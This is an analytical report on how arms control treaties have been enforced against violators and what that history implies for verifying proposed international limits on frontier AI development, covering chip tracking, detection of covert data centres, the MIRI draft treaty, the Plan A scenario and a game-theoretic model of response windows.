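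Suspending a violator's rights had no visible effect on its conduct. When the IAEA cut off most of its technical assistance to North Korea in June 1994, the country left the agency. Syria ignored the loss of its vote in the OPCW and got it back only after rebels overthrew the government the penalty was meant to influence. Both governments cared more about what they were hiding than about their standing. The prospect of suspension might deter a government that values its standing more, but that government would not appear on a list of violators.

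### Sanctions, threats and force

The best direct evidence that sanctions changed a violator's decision is a tape from May 1995. On it, Tariq Aziz argued that Iraq should admit to its biological programme so that the embargo could be eased. Two months later Iraq admitted part of the truth about the programme. But the embargo failed to produce full cooperation once Iraqi leaders had concluded that it would never end.

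Antonia Chayes doubts that sanctions on Iraq changed Saddam's policies, and says they penalised ordinary people. She also thinks that broad sanctions are evaded and hard to sustain, and that even sanctions on particular people or companies would probably not stop leaders determined to get nuclear weapons. But sanctions can limit what a government buys without changing its aims. The embargo made it harder for Iraq to rebuild its forbidden programmes, although smuggling and side deals weakened it over time.

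In other cases the punishment came too late or not at all. The Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea only after its nuclear test in 2006, more than thirteen years after the IAEA reported the country's violation. The Trump administration acted against the makers of the 9M729 missile nine years after American agencies first noticed suspicious activity. Russia and China vetoed sanctions on Syria. These failures do not refute the enforcement theory, because the penalties were not credible, but they show that a treaty's members should not count on the Security Council for credible penalties.

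Threats of force got faster results than any other remedy when the demand was specific and easy to check. Assad gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals under threat of American strikes, and Saddam let inspectors return in 2002 as an invasion force gathered. Neither government fully accounted for its weapons programs, either because it was hiding something or because it could no longer prove what it had done. Russia also pressed for the Syrian deal and offered Assad a way out, so the threat was not his only reason for accepting.

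Carrying out a threat was less successful. The four days of air strikes on Iraq in December 1998 ended the inspections they were supposed to enforce. The missile strike on a Syrian air base in 2017 may have discouraged further sarin attacks, but the government continued to use chlorine. The invasion of Iraq did settle what weapons the country had, but the war killed many people and was enormously expensive. Most of the weapons had been gone for over a decade. Antonia Chayes warns that the threat of invasion may also encourage other governments to develop nuclear weapons in secret to protect themselves. North Korea cited the American threat as a reason for leaving the NPT, though it had begun to violate its safeguards obligations long before.

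### Why compliance has to bring relief

Threats fail more often than one might expect given the strength of the countries making them. Pauly cites studies that put the success rate of American threats at 18, 29 or 31 percent, depending on how the researchers counted. These figures probably understate how well threats work, because the data omit governments that give way before anyone openly threatens them, but they still suggest that power alone is not enough to make a threat succeed.

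Scholars have usually explained such failures by saying that the target did not believe the threat or thought it could bear the pain. They tended to assume that a target that complied would be safe, because punishing it after it gave way would be expensive and pointless. Pauly's assurance dilemma challenges this assumption. A more convincing threat can make the promise of relief less convincing, so the target may see no reason to comply. Iraq's leaders faced this dilemma in the 1990s.

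Let *d* be the chance of punishment if the target defies the demand, *c* the chance of punishment if it complies, *L* the loss from punishment, and *C* the cost of complying. The target should comply when:

(*d* − *c*)*L* > *C*

Suppose *L* is 30 and *C* is 10. A target that faces a 50 percent chance of punishment if it defies the demand and a 10 percent chance if it complies should comply, because 0.4 × 30 is 12, which is more than *C*. Now suppose its opponent moves troops to the border and talks openly about removing the government, which raises the chance of punishment to 90 percent for defiance and 60 percent for compliance. The target should now defy the demand, because 0.3 × 30 is only 9. A much heavier punishment can still make compliance the better choice. That may be why Saddam readmitted inspectors in 2002, when he had little reason to trust American promises but invasion had become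 likely.

Pauly gives three reasons why targets fear punishment after complying and suggests a way to deal with each.

- **Several demands.** A target may give way on weapons and then face the same penalty over something else. The country making the threat can attach each penalty to a single demand. The United States did not do this with Iraq, where it came to link the end of sanctions to Saddam's removal.
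- **Several opponents.** One government may promise relief while another, or its own legislature, continues the punishment. It therefore has to show that it can control the others.
- **New information.** A confession may reveal offences that nobody knew about and so invite new demands. The accuser can reduce this fear by showing the target how much it already knows.

The American threat against Syria in 2013 met this standard fairly well. Assad could avoid the strikes by surrendering his chemical weapons, without giving up power. But the deal gave him no reason to correct his false declaration later, since an admission could have revived the threat. Pauly counts 21 occasions when states threatened sanctions or force to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and studies four of them in depth. His evidence is therefore stronger on how the dilemma works than on how often it decides the outcome.

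Governments seem to give much less attention to assurance than to threats. Pauly compared the US National Security Strategy documents published since 1987 and found an average of thirteen threats for every assurance that compliance would bring relief.

### A comparison of four violations

*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) examines four cases using the same twelve questions, including what the violator hoped to gain, whether it had joined the agreement willingly, and whether the responding countries agreed with one another. The cases are Krasnoyarsk, Iraq, North Korea, and Germany's evasion of the limits that the Treaty of Versailles put on its armed forces after the First World War. The publisher, an American think tank called the National Institute for Public Policy, presents the study as a historical answer to Iklé's question.

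German officers obstructed the Allied inspectors until the inspections ended in 1927, and laid the foundations for a larger army. The threat of military occupation was the most effective response, particularly when Britain and France made it together. But Britain wanted to restore stability in Europe and sympathized somewhat with German complaints, while France wanted strict enforcement. Over time both lost interest in enforcing the arms limits. When Hitler openly rejected them in 1935, the two governments only protested.

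Koch and colleagues found that nobody had deterred the violation in any of the four cases, and that only the Krasnoyarsk dispute ended in compliance without a war. They think the most important factor was usually that the violator wanted to cheat more than other countries wanted to stop it. North Korea's leaders believed their survival depended on nuclear weapons, while China feared North Korea's collapse too much to enforce sanctions strictly. In the Krasnoyarsk dispute, the two sides were about equally determined at first, but the United States stayed determined for longer.

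They also conclude that compliance is easier to enforce when a treaty has only two parties. Divisions did weaken the response to Iraq, and 59 countries held temporary seats on the Security Council during that dispute. But the evidence for two-party treaties comes from Krasnoyarsk alone. They did not include the dispute over the 9M729, which was also mainly between Washington and Moscow and ended with the collapse of the treaty.

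Their view that military threats may be the best way to make unwilling governments comply has a similar problem. It fits Germany, Iraq and to some extent North Korea, but the United States did not threaten to attack the Soviet Union over the radar. Koch and colleagues credit constant diplomatic pressure and Gorbachev's hope of a better relationship. They add that the Reagan administration relaxed its policy of linking new treaties to compliance when that was convenient. It signed the INF Treaty in 1987 while the radar was still standing. The Soviet Union therefore faced a weaker penalty for keeping the radar than American statements suggested, although Washington still withheld the strategic arms treaty.

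Koch and colleagues admit that they studied only violations, which makes deterrence look worse than it is. Their defence, that arms control agreements without any violation are rare, is weak because a treaty can suffer a few breaches and still prevent many others. Their advice does not depend on this point. They want governments to decide before signing which violations are likely and how they would respond, to have a separate team look for ways to cheat, and not to relax verification because relations have improved. The expiry of INF inspections in 2001 supports the last recommendation.

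### The case for continued talks and imperfect treaties

In *From Law Enforcement to Dispute Settlement* (1990), Chayes and Chayes proposed that parties to an arms control treaty respond to compliance problems by seeking an arrangement that would let both sides continue with the treaty, rather than by deciding whether one side is guilty and what the penalty should be. Their 1993 article added that parties should judge whether overall compliance is "acceptable" in view of the interests the treaty protects, rather than expect strict compliance with the treaty as a whole.

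Defenders of the managerial approach can fairly object that a list of famous violations leaves out the disputes that consultation resolved. American officials once mistook Soviet command posts for missile silos, for example, but few people remember this because a private explanation settled the matter. Antonia Chayes writes that there were few violations of the American-Soviet treaties of the Cold War. But she acknowledges that the commitments in them looked simple and shallow, so critics can still argue that the two countries complied because the treaties were easy to keep.

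Parties to arms control treaties have also rarely asked outsiders to help settle their disputes. UNIDIR (2019), the UN's disarmament research institute, finds this striking and notes that they have brought relatively few disputes to the International Court of Justice. Most of the consultations in these cases were talks between the accuser and the accused, with no third party to make a ruling. A court might have been more persuasive to third countries in the dispute over the 9M729, but Russia would have had to accept its jurisdiction and the United States would have had to show it secret intelligence.

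Routine cooperation also gave governments information they could not easily have obtained by punishing one another. Antonia Chayes recalls that the superpowers opened their missile silo roofs when satellites passed overhead so that each could confirm the other's declared missiles were still there. She thinks an imperfect verification system should be judged by whether a country is safer with it than without it.

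Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, similarly argue that the harm from a violation depends partly on how the other parties respond. The ABM Treaty survived the Krasnoyarsk radar, and the two governments negotiated new agreements while still arguing about it. Syria's chemical attacks did not lead many other countries to use such weapons, and North Korea's departure from the NPT did not lead many to seek nuclear weapons. Roberts had warned in 2001 that failure in both Iraq and North Korea could unravel the whole system of treaties. The damage over the next two decades was less severe, though that may be partly because most countries did not want these weapons in the first place.

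Egel and Vaynman also favour penalties that do not destroy the agreement. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed the other parties to reimpose sanctions without leaving the deal, and Iran could have them lifted again by correcting the violation. This gives a violator a reason to comply again, which it would lose if its accusers withdrew from the agreement.

Their main example of a broken treaty worth keeping is the Open Skies Treaty, under which members flew unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The United States had complained about Russian compliance since at least 2010, but in 2014 the treaty gave it important information about Russian activity in Ukraine, which it could share with allies without exposing its intelligence sources. It lost this access when it left the treaty in 2020. The case for staying is much weaker for the INF Treaty, whose inspections had already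 ended when the United States withdrew in 2019.

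## Hidden violations of an AI agreement and the chance of detecting them

No international agreement yet limits how powerful an AI system a country may build, but several groups have drafted one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting the development of more dangerous systems until it can proceed safely, while people keep using the present ones. This would be a deep treaty in Downs and colleagues' sense. A government that secretly continued development could gain a large lead while its rivals paused.

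Most draft AI agreements rely on controlling the specialised chips that developers use to train AI systems. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists computing power among the most promising things to verify, because advanced AI depends heavily on it. The rules often cap the number of calculations that may be used to train one system. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which include such caps, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. Because chips differ in speed, analysts measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one of Nvidia's H100 AI chips.

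A government could break an AI agreement by running an undeclared data centre, using a declared one for forbidden training, or doing forbidden research, and each violation leaves different evidence.

| Violation | Main evidence | Closest weapons case | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared data centre | Cooling equipment, power use, missing chips | Undeclared nuclear sites in Iraq and North Korea | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
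| Forbidden training in a declared data centre | Records of what the chips did | Weapons work in Soviet medical institutes | Lawful and forbidden work use the same machines |
| Forbidden research | Staff, notes, code, small experiments | Early Soviet work on biological weapons | It needs few chips |

Like a nuclear plant, a large data centre is expensive, hard to hide and full of equipment that only a few companies make. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of more than 500 systems, found that the largest contained over 100,000 chips and used as much power as a medium-sized city. But a picture cannot show what a data centre's chips are calculating, whereas a satellite picture was enough to show that the Krasnoyarsk radar was illegal.

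### Finding an undeclared data centre

Analysts recognise an AI data centre from outside mainly by its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is trying to hide them. A site of that size uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and could fit into a building of 2,000 square metres, but it would need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on such a small building.

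Smaller sites are much harder to tell apart from their surroundings. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel. At 100, everything fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Electricity records do not solve the problem, because the world has an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, compared with 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about 0.1 megawatts.

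The 10,000 figure comes from a single test of a program that Joshua Clymer, an AI researcher, built to recognise data centres. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the available sample and missed all four that were smaller. Four sites are too few to establish a threshold, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than researchers who use public data.

Deliberate concealment makes the estimate much less favourable. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could then rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think a site at the top of that range would be hard to hide. They say the range is very uncertain.

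Whether such detection is good enough depends on the cap. The table shows how long a site would take to reach each of three possible caps, assuming each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's maximum.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years |
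| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

A hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents would have to run for eight years to exceed a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, which leaves time for other evidence to turn up. The same site would exceed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days, and a site too small for satellites to recognise could do so within a month. So although a lower cap forbids more of the dangerous work, it is harder to verify.

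Better algorithms also let developers reach the same ability with fewer calculations, so the cap has to keep falling to cover dangerous systems. Newer chips fit the same capacity into smaller buildings, and developers can increasingly spread one training run over several sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the cap falls, finding hidden sites will become unworkable before the other parts of verification do.

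### Following the chips

Inspectors can also look for missing chips by comparing the chips they can locate with those the factories have made, much as UNSCOM looked for missing growth media in Iraq.

New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, three firms make the special memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of one essential type of machine. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for leading AI chips today.

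Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the others to China and the rest to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. The data centres Epoch has identified house only 15 percent of the total, although it searched just for large ones.

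If inspectors track every new chip, they need to find hidden chips only once, when the agreement starts. The months before the signing are therefore especially risky, as they seem to have been for the ban on biological weapons.

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China regulate AI jointly. The group estimated with 80 percent confidence that a covert Chinese project begun one year before the deal could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power. A reader quotes this estimate, from the scenario's supplement on covert projects, in the discussion of *Plan A*.

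The estimate assumes that both governments act competently. It covers only what China could divert without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation", so American agencies might still have strong suspicions. The reader reports a middle estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, but the project replied that this figure did not yet allow for detection. A cheater might therefore collect that much computing power but be unable to keep all of it secret for years.

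That is far more than the 100,000 H100-equivalents that Koopmanschap and Barten think would be hard to hide, but they were considering a single site. The scenario also assumes much more computing power than exists now. For 1.5 million to be no more than 1.4 percent of the total, the world would need at least 107 million H100-equivalents.

The danger from diverted chips depends on how fast a covert project could work. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, puts the hidden share at 1.5 percent, near the pessimistic end of the range. It reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that a state with this share would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress driven by AI systems that improve AI. If that is right, there would be a long time to respond.

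The calculation depends on how much a shortage of chips slows research. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in computing power makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8. A covert project could also save time by using algorithms that developers elsewhere had published or failed to protect. The team had differing intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario, and says it still has "substantial uncertainty" about them.

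### Forbidden training in a declared data centre

Inspectors know where a declared data centre is and can install equipment there, but they still have to find out what the data centre's chips are doing. Unlike North Korea's plutonium, a chip carries no evidence of how it was used, so inspectors need a reliable record made at the time of use.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe three technical ways to detect hidden violations. Security features inside AI chips could log the chips' activity. Devices on the cables between chips could intercept the data and check it against the work the owner has declared. Sensors could measure a site's power use, while inspectors rerun parts of the declared work on computers that both sides trust.

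*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a method meant to stop anyone from secretly sending the results of undeclared work out of a data centre. A device on each cable that connects the data centre to the outside world computes a hash, a short code that works like a fingerprint, for all the data that passes through. The owner keeps the data, and an auditor can later demand any part of it and have a protected facility check it for violations. If the owner has altered the data, it will no longer match the hash. The method cannot help to find undeclared data centres, which are outside the paper's scope.

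Checking that the declared work accounts for everything the chips have done requires very precise measurements. At the speed assumed in the table, 10,000 H100-equivalents perform about 10²⁵ calculations in 30 days. If the declared work accounts for only 90 percent of that, the remaining 10²⁴ or so calculations are enough to break the strictest cap. At a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, a measurement error of 1 percent could hide the same violation.

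Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, found a plausible way around every technical obstacle they identified. But they expect states to be able to evade the checks on chips and cables until researchers have made substantial progress. They are optimistic about what engineers could eventually build, and signing an agreement now as if the equipment already existed would be a mistake.

### Why research is harder to detect

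Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, so a lasting halt might also have to restrict research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, examines how governments could check compliance with such a restriction. The paper cites a study by Peter Barnett, which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind two well-known AI models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

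Research is the part of AI development that most resembles biology. A small laboratory can do the early work, much of it looks the same whether its purpose is lawful or not, and the resulting knowledge is easy to copy. Even a precise ban would be hard to verify, and nobody has yet agreed on which research to ban.

A covert team could do only some of its research on a few chips. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so the team would need more computing power to find out which are worth pursuing. It would also need a large data centre to make full use of a discovery. If it used a declared one, inspectors reviewing the training code there might notice an unfamiliar method. Soviet biologists likewise needed large plants to turn their research into weapons, though civilian production gave those plants a cover.

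A review of training code fails if the cheater also has a large hidden data centre, and Scher considers such sites the most difficult challenge. Independent tests of new AI models could in principle reveal the results of secret research, because an unexplained jump in ability would suggest a violation. But the testers would need access to the model, and a government could keep it secret. Such a jump also would not prove a violation, because forecasts of how much a given amount of training should improve a model are too poor.

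Advanced research has also depended on rare experts. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the number of people who would matter, which is few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. Inspectors are losing this advantage as AI systems take over more of the research. A covert project can run as many copies of an AI system as its chips allow, and the copies are harder to detect than human researchers. Once AI systems can do the research without human experts, the project will need only chips.

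### Informers and intelligence agencies

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering, neither of which needs new technology, to be the most effective ways of finding covert projects. Scher suggests modelling whistleblower rewards on a programme in which an American financial regulator pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. The programme has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could also offer asylum to informants and their families, which might matter more than money to someone living under a dictatorship.

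The chance that someone informs on a secret project rises quickly with the number of people involved. If each member independently has a 1 percent chance of informing in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 18 percent for a team of 20, 63 percent for 100 people and more than 99 percent for 500.

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that 1 percent can be far too high for a closed state. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet Western governments had no senior witness until Pasechnik defected in 1989. A covert AI project could be much smaller, with fewer people who might talk.

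*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap but will also flood intelligence agencies with disinformation and noise, which would make human sources more important. The American think tank IFP nevertheless recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without another government's cooperation. These methods would be the AI counterpart of national technical means, and agencies could start using them before anyone signed an agreement.

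### Many layers and many false alarms

The optimists' main argument is that a cheater has to escape every method of detection. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three are the technical methods for chips, cables and sensors, and the others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They think each layer could verify compliance on its own if governments developed it fully.

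Several weak layers can together make detection likely. If each of the six has a 30 percent chance of detecting a violation, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88 percent. This assumes that the layers fail independently, which will often be untrue. For example, monitoring equipment can't detect a violation in a hidden building where it was never installed. If only the three layers that rely on people and intelligence remain, the chance falls to 66 percent. Those three can also fail together, because a security service that intimidates possible informers can also coach staff for their interviews.

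Adding more methods also produces more false alarms. Suppose there are 1,000 sites, two of which are breaking the agreement. A monitoring method raises an alarm at 90 percent of the guilty sites and at 2 percent of the innocent ones. On average, it flags 1.8 guilty sites and about 20 innocent ones, so about two of every 22 alarms are real. The table shows what happens if inspectors add a second, independent method that is equally accurate.

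| Inspectors treat a site as suspect if | Guilty sites flagged, out of 2 | Innocent sites flagged, out of 998 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The only method raises an alarm | 1.8 | 20.0 | 8% |
| Either of two methods raises an alarm | 1.98 | 39.5 | 5% |
| Both methods raise an alarm | 1.62 | 0.4 | 80% |

If inspectors act on either alarm, they miss hardly any violators but have to visit about 40 innocent sites. If they wait for both, most of their suspicions will be correct, but they will miss 19 percent of violations, compared with 10 percent using one alarm alone. Inspectors might sensibly use a single alarm to decide where to ask questions, and get independent confirmation before accusing anybody.

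The second method helps much less if the same innocent activity could explain what both methods detect. Cryptocurrency mines, for example, run large numbers of computers day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 137 such mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. A mine's electricity bill and the heat from its building might both look like those of an AI data centre. A record of which chips the owner bought would be a better check, because it depends on different evidence.

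### What inspections would expose

Following up alarms means looking more closely at sites that are mostly innocent and whose owners have secrets to protect. Sceptics doubt that states would accept the necessary inspections because, as Coe and Vaynman argue, openness that reveals cheating can also reveal weaknesses. The problem may be worse for AI than for missiles, because somebody who copies a trained AI model has the finished product, while a visitor to a missile factory might learn only something about a design. Armed forces also use AI, so inspectors could learn about military plans. A rival could also use a list of data centres to choose targets for an attack.

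Baker and colleagues support verification but warn that, without restraint, it could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. Scher, another supporter, adds that governments could misuse the monitoring of researchers for political repression or to suppress lawful work. This risk is small for whistleblower channels and much greater for software that monitors everything researchers do on their computers.

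Machines could examine the secret data and report to inspectors only whether the owner has broken a rule. The sensor at a Soviet missile factory under the INF Treaty was a simpler version. But both sides have to trust the machine. If the inspectors supply it, the owner may fear that it steals data, and if the owner supplies it, the inspectors may doubt its readings. Baker and colleagues propose equipment that both sides examine in advance and small computing centres that both sides guard. In July 2026 Astral Codex Ten estimated that suitable monitoring technology would take another one or two years.

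The prospects for verification also depend on what an agreement covers. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) describes workable ways to verify some AI agreements, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI in sensitive areas such as weapons. Governments could make other agreements easier by investing early in methods that cost less and expose fewer secrets. They could also exempt military data centres from inspection, which would protect the most sensitive information but give a cheater an obvious place to hide forbidden training.

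## Managerial and enforcement remedies in proposed AI agreements

No binding international agreement limits frontier AI, the most capable systems developers can build. The United States and China, which lead the field, have so far agreed only to talk. After their presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, China confirmed plans for an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). In September, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that a new forum would meet by November. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Such a channel could help either side explain an accident or a false alarm, but it would not give either side a right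 to inspect the other.

Britain wants to go further when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four principles (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Under these, people could tell when AI goes wrong and step in, developers would disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts could check how developers manage those risks, and AI would serve good ends and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The announcement contains no limit on computing power and no penalty for a breach. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain needs the United States and China on board.

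### What would follow a suspected breach under the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those above 10²². Owners of clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep them in monitored facilities. The United States and China would form the first Executive Council and decide by consensus. A technical body under the Council would track chips, review training plans and keep a list of permitted methods.

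A country that suspected a breach would first ask for an explanation. The suspected country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the answer was unconvincing, the accuser could ask the Council for a challenge inspection. Once the Council agreed, the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials could search people and vehicles leaving it.

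Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China must both approve every inspection, so either could block inspections of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives no single country such a veto. The proposal partly compensates for this weakness by having the technical body share everything it learns with both governments, which would also run their own intelligence operations. American agencies could then assess a suspicious building in China themselves, but they could not have it inspected without China's approval.

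The draft also protects whistleblowers and their families. It cancels confidentiality contracts that would silence them, requires members to offer asylum, and makes retaliation a separate violation. The retaliation rule could be useful when the original violation is hard to prove, though a security service can still arrest an informant on another charge. Scher and colleagues considered paying informants but worried that this might look like paying citizens to betray their countries.

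If the Council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, make the violator give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could decide on its own to take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The Council would review the action afterwards. The member taking action would have to announce what would make it stop, and could not use the violation as an excuse to seize territory or change a government. These limits fit Pauly's advice to tie a penalty to a single demand, an assurance Iraq did not have in the 1990s.

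Members would also promise not to treat a justified attack as a provocation or retaliate for it, but a nuclear power is unlikely to keep that promise if its data centres are bombed. The threat is therefore much more credible against weak states than against the two countries most able to cheat. The legal basis is also doubtful, because the draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack and not to anything like a training run.

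Withdrawal would take twelve months, compared with three under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Before leaving, a country would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, and it would still face Protective Actions afterwards. Scher and colleagues concede that the penalties for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop North Korea. They suggest a stronger option: switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips.

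They also answer several objections to their plan. One is that a country with working chips could break out too quickly for others to stop it, whereas rebuilding a dismantled chip industry might take a decade or more. They would still keep the chips, because people benefit from existing AI, and rely on verification backed by the political will to enforce the rules. This assumes a lot, given how often governments lacked that will in the weapons cases. Another objection is that tracking researchers and centralising data centres could help authoritarian governments. They reply that an unregulated race would be worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

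### Plan A and its critics

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, or Plan A, is a recommendation rather than a forecast. As *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises it, the United States and China would make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers would train only in audited clusters and open their research to scrutiny. Chip makers would sell only to licensed customers, according to Astral Codex Ten, and both countries would take part in the audits.

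Plan A's main safeguard against defection is "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country could destroy the other's AI computing power, so neither should expect to gain from abandoning the agreement. This might deter an open breach, but it is much less effective against a hidden data centre, because the other side cannot destroy a site it has not found.

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls Plan A half of a deal because, it argues, the plan details how to make computing power visible to both governments but has no real procedures for making decisions. If inspectors find that 50,000 chips are missing from a declaration, somebody has to decide whether that is an error, how long the owner has to explain it and what happens next. The MIRI draft answers those questions, but in a way that gives the two most important members a veto.

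In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that verification would still depend on trust. Each government would have to trust the other's first declaration, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the bodies that settle disputes, and believe that its rival was not using inspections to spy. Plan A aims to cover about 99 percent of the world's AI computing power, but many of the systems this requires do not exist yet. Friedman also sees nothing in the plan that would keep a country in the deal as technology, leaders and relative power change.

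Some inspection work could start without new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that inspectors could already visit data centres, count chips and install cameras to check that the chips stay there. But no equipment can make governments act on what it reveals. In some of the failures imagined in Plan A's appendix, the monitoring works, but officials explain the warning away, or a leader races ahead and dares the world to stop him.

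### Why the time to respond may shrink

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built a model that addresses how fast a country that broke an AI agreement could gain a decisive advantage, and whether slower chip production would help.

In the main example, a leading country is six months ahead of a follower when both pause for 36 months. If the follower secretly resumes work on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up, because at first it advances mostly by picking up the leader's ideas, and fewer are left as the gap closes. The response window is this catch-up time minus any time the leader needs to restart its own programme.

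Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later has more computing power and catches up sooner, even though the gap in ability has not changed. After 24 months of honest compliance, the window has shrunk to 5.7 months.

The shorter the window, the more monitoring the countries need. Let *m* be the rate at which monitoring would uncover a secret programme, in findings per month, and *w* the window in months. The chance of discovery in time is:

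1 − e^(−*mw*)

In Gan's example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country before monitoring costs, an open race is worth 1.0, and a breakout that nobody answers in time is worth 3.2. A cheater caught in time ends up in the race, so compared with complying, it gains 0.7 if it escapes discovery and loses 1.5 if it is caught. Cheating has no expected benefit once the chance of discovery reaches 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or about 32 percent, which requires *m* to be at least 0.383/*w*.

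Each country must also gain at least as much from the agreement as it loses to monitoring. It gains 1.5 compared with a race and loses 27 for each unit of *m*, so neither country will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings per month. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.9 months.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed | Cost to each country | Value of the agreement after that cost |
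|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

At month 18.9 the value falls to 1.0, the same as that of a race, and after that both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can be sustained until month 31.8. After that the model no longer applies, because the pause is scheduled to end before a cheater could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot start.

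Other changes matter about as much. Cooperation ends earlier, in month 10.9, if either the leader needs two months to restart or computing power doubles every three months instead of every six. The computing power result supports the reader's suggestion of slowing chip production, which the MIRI draft would allow by letting the Executive Council cap the number of AI chips made each year. A verified promise by both countries to do the same amount of safety research extends cooperation to month 25.5, because it makes the agreement more valuable to both.

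### How far to trust the months

The dates depend on numbers that Gan chose. He had no evidence to guide the values he assumed governments place on survival and on control of AI, and he invented the cost of monitoring. The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgement. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, and that quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research. He also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a secret advance by the leader. If that window shrinks too, cooperation may end at month 12.4.

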